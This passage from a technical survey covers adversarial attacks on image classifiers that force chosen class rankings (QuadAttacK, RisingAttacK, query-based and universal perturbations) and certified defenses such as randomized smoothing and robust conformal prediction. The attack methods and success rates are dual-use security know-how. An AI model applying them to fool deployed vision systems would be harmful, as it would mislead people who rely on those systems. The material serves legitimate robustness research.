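With the longer search, the extended CW attack brought the five lowest-ranked classes to the top, in the chosen order, for every photograph. With the short search, it rarely succeeded. Distillation needed a perturbation only 9% longer for the five lowest-ranked classes than for five random ones. It needed a perturbation of length 0.47 for a single random target, and about three times that for a random ordered list of five.

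### QuadAttacK and RisingAttacK

Both losses impose more than the inequalities require. Suppose an attack on the dog photograph has reached the ranking dog, ship, truck, cat, horse. Ship and truck are already in the right order, and only dog is out of place. The extended CW loss raises ship and truck with equal weight, but pixels don't affect the two logits equally, so truck may overtake ship. The loss would correct this later, but that would take extra steps. Distillation requires particular gaps between the classes, including classes that aren't on the list. It also gives very little weight to the end of a long list. Its formula sets the desired probability of the last of 20 targets at about 0.09%, so an error there hardly changes the loss.

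QuadAttacK therefore works with the inequalities themselves. The logits are a linear function of the embedding $h$, the features that enter the network's last layer, so in terms of $h$ the inequalities are linear. Finding the nearest embedding that satisfies them is a quadratic program, a kind of problem for which fast exact solvers exist. Each round of the attack has two steps:

1. Find the embedding $\hat{h}$ closest to the current $h$ that puts the targets in order, with a margin of 0.2 between neighbours.
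2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that moves $h$ toward $\hat{h}$ and keeps the perturbation small.

Paniagua and colleagues report that QuadAttacK succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on ResNet-50 with 60 steps and random lists of ten classes, compared with 10.0% for adversarial distillation. Distillation failed completely for lists of 15 and 20. QuadAttacK produced lists of 20 in 91.8% of attempts on DenseNet-121 and 59.6% on ViT-B. Its perturbations don't transfer easily to other networks, because the attack optimises them for one network's embedding. It is also slow, at 2.5 steps per second on ResNet-50 compared with 32 for distillation.

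The smallest change to the features that reaches $\hat{h}$ doesn't necessarily correspond to the smallest change to the pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduced RisingAttacK, which solves directly for the change to the pixels. At each step, it treats the logits as linear functions of the image and looks for the smallest change that satisfies the inequalities.

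RisingAttacK makes this feasible with two simplifications. First, it keeps the logits of the $K$ targets and of the $5K$ highest-ranked other classes, and combines the rest into a single smoothed maximum. For $K = 20$, that leaves 121 logits instead of 1,000 (the paper's example gives 101). Second, it searches only among combinations of the image gradients of the gaps between these logits. To a first approximation, a component at right angles to all of these gradients would make the perturbation longer without changing any gap. The search is therefore over 120 weights instead of 150,528 colour values.

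At this point, the printed derivation wrongly multiplies both sides of a set of inequalities by a matrix that can have negative entries, which can reverse an inequality. The success rates don't depend on the derivation, since an attack counts as successful only if the network's actual ranking matches the list. But solving the problem as printed may not give the smallest perturbation.

### How long a list an attacker can dictate

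RisingAttacK was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all four networks below classified correctly, with five random lists for each length. The table shows its success rate after 60 steps and, in brackets, the average $L_\infty$ size of the successful perturbations in units of 1/255.

| Length of list | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% (1.6) | 100% (2.2) | 93.9% (1.5) | 97.9% (1.3) |
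| 5 | 95.6% (2.5) | 99.9% (3.0) | 57.1% (3.3) | 99.9% (3.1) |
| 10 | 99.4% (4.3) | 100% (6.0) | 99.4% (5.3) | 100% (4.1) |
| 20 | 83.1% (7.2) | 98.1% (11.9) | 98.6% (9.2) | 99.6% (7.2) |
| 30 | 66.4% (13.0) | 40.7% (26.8) | 95.3% (22.3) | 51.5% (20.5) |

On ResNet-50 and on DEiT-B, a vision transformer that needs less training data than ViT-B, the average perturbation for a list of 20 is still below the common budget of 8/255. Five random lists are a tiny sample, since there are almost $10^{15}$ ordered lists of just five wrong ImageNet classes, but they were not chosen to be easy. For example, one begins with mask, analog clock, slide rule and Siberian husky.

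The 57.1% success rate for lists of five on ViT-B must reflect a weakness of the attack at that length, not the network's real limit. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time with lists of ten, and a perturbation that puts ten classes in order also puts the first five in order. Each list of five is the beginning of a list of ten, apart from occasional replacements when a list contained the true class. QuadAttacK succeeded 99.8% of the time with lists of five on the same network.

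An attack's success also depends on the list. With lists of 30 classes on DEiT-B, the attack succeeded on at least one of the five lists for 98.6% of the photographs, but on all five for only 3.4%.

In the same tests, QuadAttacK reached lists of 30 in 20.8% of attempts on ResNet-50, 32.7% on ViT-B and 6.4% on DEiT-B, and never on DenseNet-121. RisingAttacK is clearly better with the same number of steps, though its steps can take longer. For a list of 30 on ViT-B, it took 43 seconds per image and QuadAttacK took 5. QuadAttacK also does much better with more computation. In the 2023 experiments, nine times as many steps cut the average $L_2$ size of its perturbations for lists of ten on ResNet-50 from 5.06 to 1.94. RisingAttacK's average was 2.08 with 60 steps, although on a different copy of the network.

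(Anyone checking the RisingAttacK tables should know that the headings for $L_1$ and $L_2$ are swapped. The $L_2$ length of a perturbation can never exceed its $L_1$ length.)

Paniagua and colleagues also made the task deliberately perverse. They took the classes that the network ranked lowest for each photograph and moved them to the top, with the very last class first. They found, to their surprise, that these lists were no harder than random ones. For lists of 30, they were easier on three of the four networks:

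| Network | Random list: success (%) | Random list: $L_2$ | Lowest-ranked list: success (%) | Lowest-ranked list: $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.4 | 7.0 | 53.4 | 5.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.7 | 14.7 | 85.2 | 10.3 |
| ViT-B | 95.3 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 7.0 |
| DEiT-B | 51.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 | 6.6 |

For a single target the usual pattern holds, and the last-ranked class needs a perturbation 9% to 21% longer than a randomly chosen class does. The reversal for long lists may occur because the 30 classes that look least like a given photograph probably have something in common, so the same pixel changes raise many of them at once. Randomly chosen classes, such as a husky and a slide rule, can have little in common, and a change that raises one may lower the other. If this explanation is right, an attacker's ability to move a whole list to the top depends less on how low the classes start than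 on whether the same changes can raise them together.

All four networks had ordinary training. The attacks would presumably do worse on adversarially trained ones.

### Attackers who see only the scores

The attack in *GSBA$^K$* uses only the probabilities of all the classes for each image the attacker submits, without the model's gradients or a surrogate model. It estimates a gradient by adding smooth random patterns to the image, recording how each one changes the probabilities, and averaging the patterns, with more weight for those that helped. In the untargeted version, a pattern helps if it narrows the true class's lead over the $K$-th best wrong class. When the attacker chooses a set of target classes, the attack favours patterns that raise the probabilities of several of them together. If three targets have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, a pattern that raises each by 0.01 is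 more useful than one that raises the third to 0.15 and lowers the others.

Once the image meets the goal, the attack looks for a smaller perturbation that still meets it. It estimates the gradient at the edge of the successful region, searches along a semicircle for a point closer to the original photograph, and repeats this until the queries run out. The table shows the success rates, in percent, on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs.

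| $K$ | Untargeted, $L_2$ up to 2: 1,000 queries | Untargeted, $L_2$ up to 2: 30,000 queries | Chosen set, $L_2$ up to 4: 10,000 queries | Chosen set, $L_2$ up to 4: 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4 | 99.3 | 71.6 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 97.2 | 45.1 | 92.0 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 93.9 | 27.3 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 92.6 | 15.0 | 63.4 |

With 1,000 queries, the attack pushed the true class out of first place four times as often as it pushed it out of the top four. With 30,000 queries, the two rates were nearly equal. Pushing the true class out of the top four still takes a larger perturbation, so the rates differ again under a tighter perturbation limit. With $L_2$ capped at 1 and 30,000 queries, the attack pushed the true class out of first place ($K = 1$) 87.9% of the time and out of the top four ($K = 4$) 61.3% of the time.

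The chosen sets are easier targets than the random lists in the white-box experiments because their order doesn't matter and each set consists of the top $K$ classes for some other photograph. The classifier therefore puts those classes at the top together for at least one image.

A smaller experiment varied the rank of the targets. It used an Inception-v3 trained to find several objects per photograph in PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes. These are the percentage success rates for 100 photographs, with perturbations limited to an $L_2$ norm of 4.

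| Target classes | One target: 10,000 queries | One target: 40,000 queries | Two targets: 10,000 queries | Two targets: 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 81 | 96 | 40 | 83 |
| Random | 41 | 75 | 9 | 53 |
| Lowest-ranked | 15 | 63 | 5 | 53 |

The attack reached the lowest-ranked class for 15% of the photographs within 10,000 queries and for 63% within 40,000. The choice of attack matters as much. Square Attack, an established method that tries random square patches, reached the lowest-ranked class only 28% of the time with 40,000 queries, and the lowest-ranked pair 3% of the time. How far down the ranking an attacker with query access can move a prediction therefore depends on the number of queries and the quality of the search, as well as the perturbation budget.

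### When the service shows only a few classes

Many commercial services don't return a score for every class. Google Cloud Vision, for example, returned at most ten labels in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a service returns the five most probable classes with their probabilities. An attacker who wants to push the true class out of the top four has all the necessary information, because the list contains the true class and the four most probable wrong classes. To push it out of the top five, the attacker also needs the probability of the fifth most probable wrong class, which isn't on the list as long as the true class is.

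A target class far down the ranking is much harder to reach. If "airliner" is in 300th place for the dog photograph, the service returns the same five labels whether a random pattern doubles airliner's probability or halves it. The attacker can calculate the total probability of the other 995 classes from the five listed, but can't tell which of them gained. Without knowing whether a pattern helped or hurt, the attacker can't estimate gradients from the scores.

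The attacker can get around this by starting with a photograph of an airliner, for which "airliner" is on the list, and changing it step by step into the dog photograph, checking each time that "airliner" is still listed. This gives the attacker the missing score, but the search tends to need many more queries because it starts very far from the dog photograph. A short list therefore makes a distant class harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, and it gives no protection against a transfer attack.

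### One perturbation for many images

In the attacks described so far, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image, so the attacker can compute it in advance without seeing the images it will be added to.

A linear classifier shows what this does to the landing class. Adding the same pattern $\delta$ to any image changes the logit of class $j$ by the same amount, $\Delta_j = w_j \cdot \delta$, where $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$. An image with logits $z_j$ then lands on the class with the largest $z_j + \Delta_j$. Suppose the pattern adds 6 to truck and nothing to the other four classes:

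| Photograph | Ranking before, with logits | After the universal perturbation | Landing rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog 5, cat 4, horse 3, truck 1, ship 0 | truck 7, dog 5 | 4 |
| Cat | cat 5, dog 4, horse 2, ship 1, truck 0 | truck 6, cat 5 | 5 |
| Ship | ship 5, truck 3, horse 1, cat 0, dog −1 | truck 9, ship 5 | 2 |

The classifier labels all three photographs as trucks after the attack, although truck had a different rank in each photograph's original ranking. An attack that looked for the smallest perturbation for each photograph separately would probably have changed the dog's label to cat and the cat's to dog. The attack's success still depends on the original ranking, because a photograph keeps its label if truck's score starts more than 6 below the top class's score.

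Neural networks aren't linear, so the same pattern changes the logits differently from image to image. A universal perturbation therefore works on them only to the extent that many images are vulnerable in the same directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that such perturbations exist for ImageNet networks, and that the networks assigned a large part of the misclassified images to a few dominant labels, even though the method didn't target those labels. The method builds the perturbation from small steps that each push one image across a nearby class boundary. These steps can add up to a pattern that sends most images to the same few classes.

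A single dominant label leaves the rest of the list largely intact, and in the table the true class is second every time. Tursynbek and colleagues also computed universal perturbations for the top $k$, which aim to push the true class off the list for most images. In the linear example, a pattern that does this for $k = 2$ must raise at least two classes, such as truck and ship. Photographs of trucks and ships would still have their true class in the top two, so the attacker would have to raise a third class to cover them as well.

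## Guarantees that the true class stays in the list

Attacks can push the true class off an ordinary classifier's list of top classes, and one attack's failure doesn't show that others would fail too. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the result for a given image, regardless of which class the attacker targets or how long they search.

The certified answer can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right and can also certify at a given radius. Proofs about large networks are hard to compute. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, too few for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's answers.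 Others had proposed it earlier, but Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius it can guarantee with normally distributed noise.

### Randomized smoothing

The method replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which predicts whichever class the network gives most often when someone adds random noise to the image. The procedure for one image is:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
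2. Classify the copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's true frequency that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. Convert the bound into a radius, or abstain if it is not above one half.

If the network gives the top class with frequency $p_1$ and the runner-up with frequency $p_2$, the smoothed classifier's prediction can't change within the $L_2$ radius

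$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a frequency into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for a frequency of 0.5 and about 1 for 0.84.

The proof uses the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked images. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, its noisy copies also move by $r$, and the two distributions still mostly overlap if $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The top class's frequency can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - r/\sigma)$, and the runner-up's can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2) + r/\sigma)$. The radius is the distance at which these two bounds are equal.

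A user receives the attacked image, not the original, but the distance between the two is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius larger than the attacker's budget, the original lies within that radius and gets the same prediction.

### How the runner-up limits the radius

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network classifies the noisy copies of a dog photograph as dog with frequency 0.60, cat 0.30, horse 0.06 and truck 0.04. Then

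$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(0.253 + 0.524) = 0.25 \times 0.777 = 0.19$$

We can check this by dividing the unrounded radius, 0.194, by $\sigma$, which gives 0.389. At that distance, dog's probability may have fallen to $\Phi(0.253 - 0.389) = 0.446$ and cat's may have risen to $\Phi(-0.524 + 0.389) = 0.446$, which would make them equal.

The radius depends on dog's lead over cat. If the other 40% were spread over four classes at 0.10 each, dog would be predicted just as often, but the radius would be 0.38.

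The same calculation for the other classes limits which ones the attacker can reach. Horse can't overtake dog within a distance of 0.45, and truck can't within 0.50. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.4 can therefore change this prediction only to cat. On ImageNet, a class that never came up in 100,000 noisy copies couldn't take first place from dog within a distance of about 0.97, even after a correction for checking 1,000 classes. Landing ranks can't establish this kind of limit, but it applies only to the smoothed classifier and only to small perturbations.

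In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that the runner-up's frequency could be as high as $1 - p_1$ instead of estimating it. In the example, this bound is 0.40, which lowers the radius to 0.13. The shortcut certifies nothing when the top class has a frequency below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still certify a radius in that case, and that it helps most when the noise is strong and the frequencies are spread over many classes. With frequencies of 0.45 and 0.20, for example, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

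Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They list the best noise level for each radius.

| $L_2$ radius | $\sigma$ | Correct without attack (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

The third row can't be right as printed. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on its frequency is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8$\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The 19% probably belongs to $\sigma = 1.00$, with 44% correct without an attack.

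More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

### Certifying a place in the top k

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the guarantee from first place to the top $k$. In the example, cat, horse and truck must all pass dog to push it out of the top three, which gives three conditions that an attacker has to meet:

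- Truck, the weakest of the three, must reach dog's frequency.
- Horse and truck together must reach twice dog's frequency.
- All three together must reach three times dog's frequency.

For the weakest $t$ classes, with a combined frequency of $p_{S_t}$, the condition can't hold until the distance $r$ satisfies

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{dog}}) - r/\sigma\big) = \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + r/\sigma\big)$$

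The attacker has to meet every condition, so the largest of the three distances is the guaranteed radius.

| Classes | Combined frequency at the start | Combined frequency at distance $r$ | Dog's frequency at distance $r$ | Distance $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.04 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.50 |
| Horse and truck | 0.10 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.53 |
| Cat, horse and truck | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.46 |

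Dog is therefore certain to stay in the top three up to a distance of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for first place. The same method gives 0.45 for the top two. Most of the gain comes from adding second place to the list, because cat can then overtake dog without pushing it off the list.

A longer list also helps when the first answer is wrong. If the photograph actually shows a cat, the smoothed classifier misclassifies it, so cat can't be certified as the top class, but it is certain to stay in the top three up to a distance of 0.31.

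Jia and colleagues used the networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows the share of images whose true class is certain to stay in the top $k$ under any perturbation with an $L_2$ length below 0.5.

| Dataset | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.6% | | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | |

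Results for other radii appear only as curves. As the radius grows, the gaps between the curves for different values of $k$ stay about as wide on ImageNet as they are without an attack, but they narrow on CIFAR-10.

Allowing five answers instead of one raises the share of ImageNet images with a guarantee by 16 percentage points, but 37% still have none at this radius. For some of those, the true class isn't in the list even without an attack. For others, the true class may stay in the list under attack, but the method can't prove it.

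The certificate also does not cover the other places on the list. An attacker could move dog to third place, behind two classes the attacker chooses, without violating the guarantee for the top three. Jia and colleagues leave guarantees for the order of the list to future work.

### Lists of varying length

A list of five classes is longer than necessary for a clear photograph and may be too short for a confusing one. Conformal prediction adjusts the length to the image. It guarantees that the list will contain the true class for a chosen share of images (the coverage), such as 90%.

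Suppose a developer sets aside 999 photographs with known classes, scores each as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the true class, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 900th score. If that score is 0.96, the list for a new photograph contains every class with a probability of at least 0.04. For the Samoyed photograph, the list would be Samoyed, Arctic fox and white wolf.

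The guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces longer lists. It does require the new photographs to come from the same source as the ones set aside, so it doesn't cover an attacker's photographs, which come from a different source.

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, using lists meant to contain the true class 90% of the time. They attacked the ordinary lists with PGD, and the lists based on smoothed scores with a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers.

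| Dataset | $L_2$ budget | Coverage of ordinary lists (%) | Coverage with smoothed scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 27.27 | 86.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 29.24 | 87.10 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 38.02 | 88.12 |

Gendler and colleagues smoothed the scores by averaging each class's score over many noisy copies of the image, using a network trained on noisy images. This restored most of the lost coverage but did not guarantee that it would reach 90%. To get the guarantee, they also raised the threshold. They applied $\Phi^{-1}$ to the averaged score, after which a perturbation of length $\delta$ can change it by at most $\delta/\sigma$, so adding $\delta/\sigma$ to the threshold keeps on the list every class that would have been there without the attack. With this method, called RSCP, coverage under attack was slightly above 90% on all three datasets.

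The higher threshold makes the lists longer. Suppose the probabilities for the Samoyed photograph are averages over noisy copies, and the threshold without an attacker still corresponds to a probability of 0.04. If $\delta$ is half of $\sigma$, the ratio used in most of these experiments, the required probability falls to 0.012 and the list still has three classes. If $\delta$ equals $\sigma$, it falls to 0.003, and the list also includes Pomeranian, Great Pyrenees and perhaps a few others. Across the datasets, the RSCP lists were longer on average than the lists made with smoothed scores alone, which were longer than the ordinary lists.

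The original guarantee assumed that the averages were exact, but a limited number of noisy copies gives only estimates. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrected the guarantee to allow for this error. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without further changes, the corrected method often produces trivial lists, such as a list of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which always contains the true class but is useless. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), two additions to the corrected method, one applied during training and one afterwards, shorten the lists considerably.

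### Robust lists from a single noisy copy

The early corrected methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to keep the lists acceptably short. BinCP, introduced in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), needs about 200. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs one.

Their method, RCP1, doesn't protect the score of each class. It adds noise once to each photograph set aside and once to each new one, and aims for a higher coverage than the user needs, so that an attack can't lower it below the target. For a target of 90%, the higher coverage is

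$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.90) + r/\sigma\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a budget of 0.25 requires 96.3%, a budget of 0.5 requires 98.9%, and a budget of 1 requires 99.95%. For a budget of 1, the developer therefore needs almost 2,000 photographs with known classes to set a threshold. With fewer photographs, the list has to include every class to meet the target.

On ImageNet with a budget of 0.25, RCP1 produced lists about as long as those from BinCP with 64 to 128 noisy copies. With a pipeline that removes the noise before a vision transformer classifies the image, RCP1 took 2 minutes 46 seconds to process 5,000 images, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours.

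RCP1's lists vary more from run to run than BinCP's because each depends on a single draw of noise. RCP1's guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed in advance. BinCP is the better choice when there is enough computing power to run many noisy copies of the input.

Some methods don't use noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* calculates limits on the scores by analysing the network, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. Both need one pass through the network per image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues report that these methods' budgets are about ten times smaller, such as 0.02 instead of 0.25. At those small budgets, RCP1 gave shorter lists on CIFAR-10.

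### Small budgets and slow certificates

The budgets in these guarantees are far below those in most attack experiments. An $L_2$ length of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet input, changes each colour value by a third of one step out of 255. With 100,000 noisy copies, the method can certify first place only up to an $L_2$ length of 3.8$\sigma$. Covering the whole $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (an $L_2$ length of about 12) would therefore take a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2 for colour values between 0 and 1, and noise that strong would hide most of the photograph from the network.

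Still, a guarantee at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 covers larger changes to the image than Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, on average, to change an undefended ImageNet network's top prediction.

Certifying an ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card. All 50,000 validation images would take about 1,530 hours, in line with the figure of over 1,500 in *RRISE* (2026). Predicting a class without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. But the classifier then abstains when the two leading classes are too close, which happened for 12% of unattacked images. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can bring the two classes closer together and make the classifier abstain more often.

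Newer methods need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the slow certificate with a quick test calibrated on unlabeled images, without training a new network. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, standard smoothing with 2,000 passes certified 70% of the images, and 56% of all images were both certified and correctly classified. The quick test took one pass, plus 50 to choose the label, and approved 56% of the images, including any with the wrong label.

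The quick test has a weaker guarantee. Averaged over all kinds of images, at most 5% of inputs can lead it to approve a prediction that an attack has changed. The rate for one class could be much higher, so someone who attacks only photographs of venomous snakes might fool the test on far more than 5% of them.

Standard smoothing can also issue a false certificate, but the chance is usually below 0.1% per image. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses and favours networks with a guaranteed limit on how fast their outputs change. Such guarantees are deterministic, but they may cover fewer images. In a comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was 35% for a 2023 deterministic method and 56% for smoothing, though the networks differed.

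### Lists too long to use

Coverage alone doesn't show whether a list is useful. A system could reach 90% by listing all 1,000 classes for nine photographs in ten and nothing for the tenth. Average length can mislead too. If half the lists contain one class and the rest contain all 1,000, the average is about 500. If every list contains 100 classes, the average is much lower, but none is short enough to act on. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore also report how many lists have fewer than five classes, and check that those short lists still reach the promised coverage.

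The guaranteed coverage is an average over images, as in the quick test. The lists could contain the true class for 99% of dog images and 60% of snake images and still reach 90% coverage overall.

An attacker may also try to lengthen the lists. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that changes the image to put as many classes as possible on the list. Robust conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because adding wrong classes doesn't remove the true one. In the app for hikers, such an attack could turn "garter snake" into a list of all 17 snakes. The list would still contain the right answer, but the hiker would no longer know whether the snake was dangerous.
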